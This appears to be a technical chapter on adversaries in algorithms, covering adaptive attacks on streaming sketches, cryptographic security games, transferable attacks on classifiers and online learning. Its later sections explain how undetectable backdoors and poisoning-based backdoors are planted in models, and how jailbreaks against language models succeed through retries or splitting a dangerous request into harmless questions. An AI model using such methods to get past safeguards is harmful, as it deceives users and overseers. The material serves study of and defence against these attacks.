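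The left side is the best randomized algorithm's expected cost on its worst input. The right side is the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm when the inputs follow the hardest distribution $Q$. An average over $Q$ can therefore replace an adversary in determining how well any algorithm could do. An easier distribution gives only a lower bound on the worst-case expected cost, and there is no reason to expect a natural distribution to be the hardest. Finding the hardest one is usually impractical because there are too many possible algorithms and inputs to list.

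A tester cannot use the principle to certify a particular system by running it on the hardest distribution. A searcher who always opens the boxes in order from 1 to 100 also averages 50.5 attempts when the hider chooses at random, but needs 100 against a hider who knows the order. The average matches the worst case only for a searcher who randomizes well.

Random choices can save much more than half the work. *Can noise have power?*, an online discussion, gives the example of a list of $n$ bits in which either a third or two thirds are ones. A deterministic rule may have to read $2n/3+1$ bits to decide which. For three million bits, that means reading over two million, whereas taking the majority of 101 bits chosen at random gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand times. If the bits are already in random order, reading the first 101 works just as well, so random sampling helps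 only when an adversary might have chosen the order.

### A distribution that is hard for every algorithm

The hardest distribution normally depends on the problem. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, studied one that is nearly the hardest for all algorithms at once. The *universal distribution* gives an input $x$ a weight of

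$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)},$$

where $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. Regular inputs have short programs and therefore large weights. A list already in order is an example, and it is also the worst case for simple versions of quicksort.

Suppose an adversary runs an algorithm on every input of length $n$ and selects the first one with the longest running time, $T(n)$. A short program can describe this procedure, so the selected input cannot have a very small weight under the universal distribution. Li and Vitanyi prove that it has at least a fraction $1/c$ of the total weight of inputs of that length, where $c$ depends on the algorithm but not on $n$. The average running time is therefore at least $T(n)/c$, which is within a constant factor of the worst case. In terms of density ratios, no adversary with a short description can make an input more than $c$ times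 as likely as the universal distribution does.

This has no practical use, partly because the constant $c$ can double with every bit in the adversary's description. A 100-bit description allows a $c$ of around $10^{30}$, which is too large for the average to give any useful assurance about the worst case.

Another obstacle is computing the distribution, since no program can calculate $K(x)$ for every $x$. A tester could try to draw inputs by running random programs and collecting what they print, but many would never finish, and no general method can tell which. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, proved that no distribution computable in polynomial time makes the average equal the worst case for all algorithms whose running time grows faster than linearly. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, limited the programs' running time to obtain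 a universal distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but they had to assume that certain computations are hard.

### Queries that reveal the coins

Universal hashing protects against an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the keys in advance. An adaptive adversary may learn about the function by watching how the table responds. Suppose the response time shows whether a new key shares a bucket with some chosen key. The attacker can try random keys and keep the ones that collide with the chosen key. About one in 1,000 will collide, so a million tries yield about 1,000 colliding keys, without the attacker knowing $a$ or $c$.

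Random samples are open to a similar attack, which Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe. A program receives 10,000 numbers one at a time and keeps each with probability 1%. An adversary who sees which ones it keeps starts with 0.5. Whenever the program keeps a number, all later numbers are larger, and whenever it discards one, all later numbers are smaller. The sample then consists of the smallest numbers in the whole stream, about 100 of them, although every coin was fair. (Halving the remaining range each time requires very precise numbers, so on 64-bit integers this simple version would stop after about 64 steps.)

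Woodruff and Zhou mainly study *sketches*, which are small random summaries of data too large to store. One classic sketch estimates the sum of the squared counts of $n$ items, which is high when a few items dominate. It gives each item a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and keeps a running total of the counts multiplied by their signs. The square of this total is right on average for any data fixed before the signs are chosen.

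An attacker who can add and remove items and see the estimate each time can learn which items have the same sign. With one copy each of items 1 and 2 in the data, the estimate is 4 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ. The attacker then replaces item 2 with item 3, then item 4, and so on, which takes 999 tests for 1,000 items. If 500 items have the same sign, the attacker submits one copy of each, and the sketch returns 250,000 when the true answer is 500.

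Practical sketches keep many totals instead of one, but that only postpones the failure. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that an attacker can defeat any linear sketch, meaning any fixed set of weighted sums, unless it has almost as many sums as there are items. At that size, one might as well store the data. The attack proceeds as follows:

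1. Send random inputs and keep those that the sketch reports as large. On average, these are slightly aligned with the hidden weights.
2. Combine them to find one direction that the sketch measures almost perfectly.
3. Repeat with inputs that avoid the directions already found, until hardly any are left.
4. Send either nothing at all or a large input that the sums barely register. The sketch cannot tell which it received.

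The number of queries the attack needs grows only polynomially with the size of the sketch, so limiting the attacker to feasible computations does not help. Neither does adding fresh noise to the answers, if the weights stay the same. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied CountSketch, a popular method of finding the most frequent items. They found that the standard estimator fails after a number of queries roughly equal to the size of the sketch. Their repaired version lasts for roughly the square of that number.

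Feedback can make inputs depend on an algorithm's randomness even without an attacker. Hardt and Woodruff mention a grocery store that estimates its best-selling items from a sketch and changes its stock accordingly. Later sales then depend on the sketch's random weights, and the usual proof of accuracy no longer applies.

### Using coins before they leak

If the data can only grow, a program can keep several independent sketches and use them in turn. It repeats its last answer until the true value has roughly doubled, then gives a new answer from the next sketch. A value that starts at 1 and never exceeds a billion can double only 30 times, so about 30 sketches are enough for a rough estimate. By the time an attacker learns anything about one sketch's random choices, the program has stopped using that sketch. Other methods hide the random choices by adding noise, using *differential privacy*,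 a technique for protecting personal data. They need far fewer copies when the answer changes often.

Deletions make this harder because the value can rise and fall indefinitely, which would use up any fixed supply of sketches. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a robust algorithm that starts new sketches, with new coins, while the data are arriving. Its memory grows more slowly than the number of items, which researchers had widely believed was impossible for a robust algorithm.

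A new sketch has not seen the earlier data $z$, only the later changes $q$. The required sum of squares is

$$\lVert z+q\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + 2\langle z,q\rangle + \lVert q\rVert^2.$$

If the later changes are unrelated to the earlier data, the middle term is small, and the algorithm can add the old sketch's estimate for $z$ to the new one's for $q$. If the middle term is large, $q$ must resemble $z$, so the algorithm can use $q$ to improve its approximation of the earlier data. Each mistake leads to such an improvement, which limits the number of mistakes and how much information the old sketch has to reveal.

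In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues reduced the memory to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. They checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Ordinary sketches need about the same amount, so for this problem, protection against an adaptive adversary with unlimited computing power requires almost no extra memory.

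The same work applies to how developers measure failure rates. The usual error bounds for a random test set assume that nobody chose the system after seeing results on that set. A developer who keeps adjusting a system to its test results is an adaptive adversary, though an unintentional one. Estimating $k$ failure rates to within $\alpha$, with each system depending on earlier results, would take about $k/\alpha^2$ examples if the developer collected a new sample each time. The new method shows the developer slightly altered answers instead of the raw scores, and needs about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ examples, again apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 systems and an error of one percentage point, this reduces the number of examples from 100 million to about 20,000.

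All these repairs assume that the adversary sees only the outputs. Woodruff and Zhou also consider an adversary who can read the program's memory, including its random bits. Against such an adversary, estimating sums of squares generally requires memory proportional to the number of items. Some other tasks still need little memory, provided that the adversary cannot solve certain hard computational problems. One example is recovering a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero.

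## Security against every efficient adversary

Cryptographers accept that a system's outputs often contain enough information to work out its secret random choices. A long enough encrypted message usually determines the key, so someone who knows part of the text could find the key by trying every possibility. Encryption still protects the message because that search takes far too long. Cryptographic guarantees therefore assume a limit on how much an adversary can compute. Within that limit, they cover every method of attack, including methods nobody has invented yet.

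### A game with two messages

Cryptographers define security through a game between an adversary and a referee. One common version, which the lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives The hybrid argument* set out, goes like this:

1. The referee draws a random key and flips a fair coin.
2. The adversary names two messages of equal length, such as "attack" and "defend".
3. The referee encrypts the first message if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and gives the adversary the result.
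4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time. The encryption is secure if no adversary within the computing limit can do noticeably better. This definition doesn't depend on what people usually write, because the adversary may choose whichever two messages are easiest to tell apart.

In a stricter version, from lecture slides by the cryptographer Mihir Bellare, the adversary submits many pairs and chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. The referee encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. This version rules out any method that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The adversary submits "attack" and "attack", then "attack" and "defend". The two ciphertexts match if the referee is encrypting the left messages and differ otherwise, so the adversary wins every time, however long the key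 is. A secure method therefore has to add something new to each encryption, such as fresh random bits.

Bellare measures success by the adversary's *advantage*:

$$\text{Adv}(A) = \Pr[A \text{ answers “right”} \mid \text{right}] - \Pr[A \text{ answers “right”} \mid \text{left}].$$

If a fair coin decides between left and right, an adversary with advantage $\varepsilon$ guesses correctly with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. Blind guessing therefore has an advantage of 0, and always being correct has an advantage of 1.

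These probabilities are taken over the key, the random bits in the encryption and any coins the adversary flips, but not over messages, because the adversary chooses those. Averaging over keys is unavoidable because, for any particular key, there is an adversary that has the key written into its program and always wins. A guarantee can therefore hold only for a key that the referee draws at random, independently of the adversary.

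### Polynomial time and negligible probability

Theorists define "noticeably better" by letting the key length $n$ grow. An adversary runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most $n^d$ steps for some fixed $d$. A function $\mu(n)$ is *negligible* if, for every $c$, it stays below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. An encryption method is secure in this sense if every polynomial-time adversary has a negligible advantage.

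Repeating an attack $n^d$ times multiplies its chance of success by at most $n^d$, and a negligible function multiplied by $n^d$ is still negligible. An efficient adversary therefore cannot turn a negligible chance of success into a substantial one by retrying, which is how attackers on language models often succeed.

However, the definition guarantees nothing about any particular key length. The function $2^{-n/1000}$ is negligible, but at $n = 128$ it equals 92%. Conversely, an attack that takes $n^{30}$ steps runs in polynomial time, but for a 128-bit key that is $2^{210}$ steps, which nobody could carry out.

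### Concrete security

Engineers choosing a key length need actual numbers. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai et al., 2000) analyses common encryption methods using statements of the form "no attack that runs in time $t$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$".

The simplest attack is to guess the key. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, so an attacker who tries $2^{40}$ different keys, about a trillion, finds the right one with probability $2^{40}/2^{128} = 2^{-88}$. The table is based on a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

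| Guesses | Time | Chance of finding the key |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{40}$ | 18 minutes | $2^{-88}$, or 1 in 300 trillion trillion |
| $2^{64}$ | 585 years | $2^{-64}$, or 1 in 18 quintillion |
| $2^{80}$ | 38 million years | $2^{-48}$, or 1 in 280 trillion |

Because the owner drew the key at random, every order of guessing is equally good. This was not true of the earlier search for one fixed bad input among a million. If the owner uses a pet's name instead, attackers will start with popular names and the calculation no longer applies.

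An attack's *work factor* is the amount of computation it takes divided by its chance of success. Guessing a 128-bit key has a work factor of $2^{128}$ in every row of the table, so an attacker gains nothing by making a smaller attempt.

A security claim covers every attack that takes the same amount of computation, not just the guessing shown in the table. Nobody has proved such a claim outright for a practical cipher with a short key. Cryptographers rely instead on years of failed attacks and on proofs that connect the security of one scheme to the difficulty of another problem.

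### Reductions

A *reduction* is a procedure that uses any successful attack on a scheme to solve another problem. If that problem is too hard for anyone to solve, no successful attack can exist.

Suppose that no adversary running in time $t$ can tell which of two messages a single ciphertext hides with advantage above $\varepsilon$, even if it can have other messages encrypted. To see what an adversary could do with $q$ pairs of messages, imagine $q+1$ versions of the game. In version $i$, the referee encrypts the right-hand message for the first $i$ pairs and the left-hand message for the rest. Version 0 uses only left-hand messages, version $q$ uses only right-hand messages, and neighbouring versions differ in one ciphertext.

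Suppose an adversary can tell version 0 from version $q$ with advantage $\delta$. The differences between neighbouring versions add up to $\delta$, so on average each is $\delta/q$. We can therefore attack a single ciphertext by picking one of the $q$ positions at random, putting the unknown ciphertext there, having the other messages encrypted to match, and repeating whatever the adversary answers. This has an advantage of $\delta/q$, which cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, so

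$$\delta \le q\,\varepsilon.$$

The reduction takes some computation, so the bound holds for adversaries that use slightly less computation than $t$. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$ and a million messages, the limit on the advantage rises to about $2^{-40}$, or one in a trillion. This loss doesn't matter in the asymptotic definition, but a designer has to allow for it when choosing a key length.

A series of reductions ends at a problem that cryptographers simply assume is hard, and it has to be hard for nearly every key. A few hard cases would not be enough. Finding a factor of a whole number is trivial for half of all whole numbers, because they are even. RSA, a widely used encryption system, therefore multiplies two large random primes, which gives a number that nobody knows how to factor with an ordinary computer. (A large quantum computer could do it.)

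Cryptography still relies on an average-case claim, which is useful because the defender draws the key from the distribution. An attacker can choose the messages, the timing and the method, but not the key.

### Lattice problems in December 2026

Some problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, have the rare property that an efficient method for solving random cases would also solve the hardest cases of a related problem. Several new cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers are based on these problems. One of these standards, ML-KEM, now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

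On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal version of its Claude model, that attacks the *module lattices* used in ML-KEM. These lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size $n$, the attack takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. This grows more slowly than any exponential, so enlarging the blocks adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

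The attack does not threaten the current standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that it would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest versions. The notation $O(\log n)$ hides a constant that matters greatly here. Both $n^{\log_2 n}$ and $n^{16\log_2 n}$ count as $n^{O(\log n)}$, but at the standard block size of 256 the first is $2^{64}$, which would be alarming, and the second is $2^{1024}$.

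Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack that runs on ordinary computers. OpenAI's refutation in October of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, has separately led to slightly better attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

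*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency wants organizations to upgrade at once. These recommendations are compatible because the upgrade replaces older systems such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards, but urges cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI can now do.

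A figure such as $2^{-88}$ therefore holds only if no attack is better than guessing. The chance that someone will read a particular message within 20 years is much larger, mostly because somebody may steal the key or discover a better algorithm, and calculations over keys and coins include neither event.

### Attacks that fool every model

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a paper they revised in October 2026, apply the same kind of definition to learned models. The attacker may submit any input at all. The defender answers it and can also flag it as suspicious. They define two opposing goals:

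- A **transferable attack** is a single method of producing inputs that works on every defender within a computing limit. The defenders get a substantial share of the inputs wrong, and flag them about as often as natural ones.
- An **adversarial defence** is a published model with a flagging rule. The model makes few errors on natural inputs. Against every attacker within a computing limit, it either still answers mostly correctly or flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate.

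An attack has to use questions that are hard to answer and also look natural. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since an attacker can send bizarre questions that nobody can answer or ordinary questions that nobody would flag.

In one example, sealed boxes each contain a card that reads "yes" or "no", and a label on the outside repeats the answer. The task is to say what is on the card. In ordinary use every label is correct, so a model that reads the label never fails. If an attacker labels the boxes at random, this model is wrong half the time. No other model can do better, or even detect the attack, without seeing into the box.

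Gluch and colleagues build such boxes from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key $pk$ but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A natural input is $(pk,\ y,\ \text{Enc}(pk,y))$, where the bit $y$ is the correct answer. The attacker sends $(pk,\ y',\ \text{Enc}(pk,y))$ with a random bit $y'$. A defender who was right more than half the time would be guessing encrypted bits better than chance, and could use the same method to win the two-message game. The label-reading model has failure probability $p = 0$ on natural inputs but fails on half of the attacker's inputs.

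### One side wins with the square of the other's resources

Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence, if the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. Ignoring constants, the winning side can beat every opponent limited to a million operations by using a trillion.

The proof considers a game between attackers and defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}$, in which the defender scores for correct answers and for distinguishing the attacker's inputs from natural ones. By the minimax theorem, one side must have a good randomized strategy. A nearly optimal strategy needs to mix only about $\sqrt{S}$ programs, each of size about $\sqrt{S}$, so a single program of size about $S$ can carry it out.

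The result is not obvious without the minimax theorem. If no transferable attack exists, each attack fails against some defender, but possibly a different one each time. An adversarial defence has to withstand every attack with one model. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved an earlier version in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* with a third possibility, a hidden watermark that proves who trained the model, but the new proof does not need this third possibility.

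The theorem's guarantees are much weaker than cryptographic ones. With one choice of parameters, either an attack makes every defender wrong at least 10% of the time, with flag rates within one percentage point of normal, or a defence exists. That defence may still get almost 25% of an attacker's inputs wrong, and it may do even worse if it flags them at a rate that differs from normal by 0.005 percentage points. Detecting that difference could take hundreds of millions of inputs.

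Gluch and colleagues call the result good news in both cases, because developers can either use a defence or stop looking for one. The second outcome may help someone planning research, but it is bad news for anyone who has already deployed a vulnerable model.

### Computing after the question arrives

The proof relies on each input in a classification task having one correct answer, so if two defenders disagree, at least one is wrong. The proof does not apply to generative tasks, such as writing a program, where two different answers may both be valid. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the stronger side has slightly less than a quadratic advantage.

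The task involves a long calculation in which each step uses the result of the previous one. A question gives the state of the calculation after $\ell$ steps, with a proof that the state is genuine. A valid answer gives a state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on. Natural questions come from near the beginning of the calculation, and half of them are encrypted in a way that hides $\ell$ but still allows computation.

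Suppose a developer can compute a trillion steps during training. The published model can store a few late states from that computation and use them to answer every natural question. But an attacker can feed each of the model's answers back to it as the next question. After at most about two million rounds, the model has no later state to answer with. The attacker then encrypts the question the model could not answer, and the model cannot distinguish it from a natural one.

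A defender allowed to compute after seeing the question only has to continue from the state given in the question. At a trillion steps, this takes about a million more steps. This defender succeeds where every fixed model with the same training budget fails, and because it needs so little computation, no transferable attack exists either.

The result is formal evidence that spending computing time on each question can make a system more robust. Gluch and colleagues point to experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they had more time, except when attackers managed to shorten or divert the reasoning. But the defender in the proof does a separate calculation without using the trained model, so the theorem does not show that a language model becomes safer by thinking longer. It is still unknown whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence at a full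 quadratic advantage.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can pass every efficient test and still fail on inputs its maker chooses.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a check for a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text. A customer who pays the company learns how to alter the last digits of the requested amount and other minor details so that they contain a valid signature, and the model then approves the loan. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that the model treats differently from a model without the check. Such applications almost never occur in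 the natural distribution, so the model's measured accuracy stays the same.

This construction defeats tests that only submit inputs, but someone who read the program might notice the signature check. For two simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a maker who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can hide the tampering even from someone with full access to the model and its training data. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, which for one of the methods is a lattice problem.

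An attacker who can only corrupt the labels of training examples has much less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a rule planted this way must be easy to learn, because the training process learned it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, a secret rule too hard for the defender to recover was also too hard for the attacker to plant. But the defender first needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to obtain.

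### What language models lack

Nobody has a reduction showing that anyone who can break a language model's safety training could also solve a hard problem such as factoring large numbers. Most of the reductions for learned models described here protect the attacker, whose inputs or backdoor stay hidden because the defender cannot break the cryptography that conceals them. Some researchers have used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist every efficient attacker, as Gluch and colleagues mention, but only for tasks designed to make this possible.

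An attacker's success against a language model is also hard to define. In the two-message game, the referee only compares the guess with the coin, but whether an answer is harmful depends on who judges it and on what the reader already knows and intends to do. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into questions that are each harmless on their own, so judging each answer separately would miss the harm.

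Even a precise definition of security protects only against the attacks it describes. The British bank whose customers' cards could be altered encrypted their PINs, but the thief never had to break the encryption. A suitable definition would have counted it as a win for the adversary if a card with a changed account number was accepted. The bank could have met that definition by adding a 128-bit code, computed with a secret key from the PIN and the account number. If the code was sound, a thief who guessed it would succeed with probability $2^{-128}$ per attempt.

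Known attacks on language models also need far fewer operations than a cipher is expected to withstand. The more computationally demanding attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-parameter model needed 400 trillion operations, which is less than $2^{49}$. Cryptographers would call a cipher broken if an attack on it needed so few. Even an attack that runs for a full day on a machine performing a quadrillion operations a second uses only about $2^{66}$ operations, and if it can run in parallel, ten thousand such machines finish it in nine seconds.

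A cipher's designer can double the work of guessing a key by adding one bit to it, with almost no effect on users. Developers of language models know of no comparable adjustment. An attacker who finds one person's key after a day of computing can read only that person's messages, but a reliable jailbreak can work for everyone who copies it.

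## Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Cryptographic guarantees depend on a secret key and a limit on the adversary's computing power, but guarantees in *online learning* can hold without either. An online learner makes a series of predictions, finds out after each one whether it was right, and can change its method between predictions. The guarantees require no assumptions about how the inputs arise, so an adversary may choose all of them. No learner can guarantee a low error rate under these conditions, because the adversary could decide every correct answer by flipping a coin. The guarantees instead compare the learner's errors with those of a fixed rule on the same inputs.

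### Competing with the best of 100 experts

Suppose 100 forecasters each say every day whether it will rain, and a learner has to decide whom to follow. After $T$ days, the learner's *regret* is its own number of errors minus that of the best forecaster:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

Here $i_t$ is the forecaster the learner follows on day $t$, and $\ell_t(i)$ is 1 if forecaster $i$ is wrong that day and 0 otherwise.

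A learner that always follows the forecaster with the best record so far can be wrong every day. An adversary who knows this rule can make the current leader wrong each day and everyone else right. The 100 forecasters then take turns being wrong, so the best of them errs on only 1% of days. An adversary can also cause a learner that uses any other deterministic rule to be wrong every day.

The Hedge algorithm, also called weighted majority, avoids this by choosing at random. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps:

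1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. Pick a forecaster at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow that forecast.
3. Once the weather is known, multiply the weight of every forecaster who was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$. Then return to step 2.

For $K$ forecasters and $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K},$$

a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes to Freund and Schapire. With 100 forecasters and 10,000 days, each error costs a forecaster about 6% of their weight, and the regret is at most about 152 errors, or 1.5% a day. If the best forecaster is wrong on 10% of days, the learner is wrong on at most 11.5% on average.

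The proof tracks the total weight. Let $L$ be the learner's expected number of errors and $L^*$ the best forecaster's. The total starts at $K$ and shrinks whenever the learner is likely to be wrong, so it ends at no more than $K e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$. It also cannot end below the best forecaster's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Comparing the two gives

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

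The chosen $\eta$ makes both terms equal, at about 76 each. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) proves that an adversary can force this much regret on the algorithm, so a better analysis would not lower the bound.

The bound grows slowly with the number of forecasters. With 10,000 of them, it rises only from 152 to 215. The only probability in the guarantee comes from the learner's random picks. The adversary may know all the weights and every earlier pick, as long as it chooses each day's weather before seeing that day's pick.

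### Learning a threshold

The bound for Hedge is infinite when there are infinitely many rules to compete against. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a learner must predict whether the part will fail at each temperature in a sequence. Every possible threshold is a rule, and one of them is right at every temperature.

This is easy if the temperatures are drawn independently from one distribution. The learner stores the highest temperature the part survived and the lowest at which it failed, and can err only on temperatures between them. The $t$-th temperature falls in this gap with probability at most $2/t$, because it must be closer to the threshold than every earlier temperature on the same side. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to fewer than 20 errors on average.

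An adversary can instead ask about the middle of the gap every time and declare the learner's answer wrong. It starts at 50 degrees. If the learner says the part fails, the adversary says it survives and asks about 75. Some gap always remains, and any threshold inside it fits all the adversary's answers so far, so the learner is wrong in every round even though a perfect rule exists. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the adversary can also choose its answers at random and make the learner wrong in half the rounds on average.

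Two measures of a class of rules describe the difference:

- The **VC dimension**, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1. A threshold can give either answer at one temperature, but no threshold makes the part fail at 40 degrees and survive at 60.
- The **Littlestone dimension** is the largest number of questions an adversary can ask, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, so that every possible series of answers fits some rule. For thresholds it is infinite.

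A class is learnable from independent data if its VC dimension is finite. Learning from arbitrary sequences requires a finite Littlestone dimension, as Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) explain in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*.

For a single threshold, the dimension is infinite partly because the readings can be infinitely precise. If the thermometer has only 1,000 possible readings, the learner can answer by majority vote among the thresholds it has not yet ruled out. Each error then rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most nine errors.

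Montasser and colleagues keep the infinite precision but make the comparison easier for the learner. In one version, they count a rule as right about an input only if it also gives the correct answer for every input within a small distance. Suppose this distance is a tenth of a degree. After ten halvings, every question lies within a tenth of a degree of every remaining threshold, so the best rule starts to collect errors too. For 10,000 rounds, the regret against this weaker benchmark is at most about 270. (Another approach, smoothed analysis, limits how precisely the adversary can place its questions.)

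### Data sources with limited computing power

Weather and disease do not set out to confuse a learner, even though each day's data depend on the day before. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, assume only that an unknown program generates the inputs within a known, polynomial time limit. They prove that one algorithm can then learn any class with a finite VC dimension $d$. Its expected regret is at most a constant times

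$$d\log T + d\,K^2\,2^K,$$

where $K$ is now the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the inputs in time.

The algorithm first generates practice inputs from a time-limited version of the universal distribution, which gives more weight to the output of short programs. It uses them to build a finite list of rules, one of which is likely to agree closely with the true rule, and then runs Hedge on the list. The real source makes no sequence more than about $K^2 2^K$ times as likely as the practice distribution does. This bound on the density ratio also limits how much worse the list can do on the real inputs than on the practice inputs.

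For a program of only 20 bits, $K^2 2^K$ is about 420 million, so the bound is useless until the learner has seen far more inputs than that. A second algorithm replaces $K^2 2^K$ with $K$, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem therefore mainly shows what is learnable in principle.

The theorem also requires that the true rule belong to the class and be fixed before the source draws the inputs. For example, a short program might start at 50 degrees and keep moving up or down at random, halving its step each time. If the true threshold is fixed in advance, the inputs soon move away from it. On average, only two fall inside the gap, and the learner can work out all the later answers.

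If the answers may depend on the inputs, someone can run the same program and label each temperature by the direction the program moves next. A move up from 50 means the part survives at 50, and a move down means it fails. Some threshold still fits every answer, but each answer is now a coin flip whose result is not yet available to the learner, so the learner is wrong half the time, even with access to the program.

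The source also draws every input before the first prediction, so the inputs cannot depend on the learner's predictions. This condition rules out most attackers. The adversary who keeps asking about the middle of the gap needs only simple arithmetic, so a limit on computing power would not stop it.

Voitovych and colleagues show that if the true rule lies outside the class, sampling complete practice sequences is no longer enough for learning, even for thresholds. A simulator that can continue from any given past makes learning possible again. They construct such simulators for some physical systems, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient simulator of this kind can work for every efficient source.

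### Ranges that contain the answer 90% of the time

Some forecasters give a range that should contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. Standard *conformal prediction* makes the range just wide enough to have contained 90% of past values. This works if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely, but it can fail when conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every result. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, here 0.1. In round $t$, the method makes the range wide enough to have contained a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past values, and then updates $\alpha_t$:

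$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next range. A success raises it by 0.001, which narrows the range slightly.

Let $M_T$ be the number of misses in the first $T$ rounds. For every sequence of outcomes,

$$\left|M_T - \alpha T\right| \le 1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}.$$

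If $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right side is 91 for a sequence of any length. Over 10,000 rounds, the ranges therefore miss between 909 and 1,091 times, which puts the miss rate within 0.0091 of the target. The bound holds because $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. The number of misses can therefore never get far from its target.

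This guarantee involves no probability, even over the method's own choices. It limits a count over the whole period, so it gives no assurance about any particular day. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), long-run coverage of this kind is generally the best one can hope for on arbitrary sequences.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, the standard method's ranges missed the actual value far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method's ranges contained it close to 90% of the time. The adaptive method also performed well on the other 11 stocks they examined.

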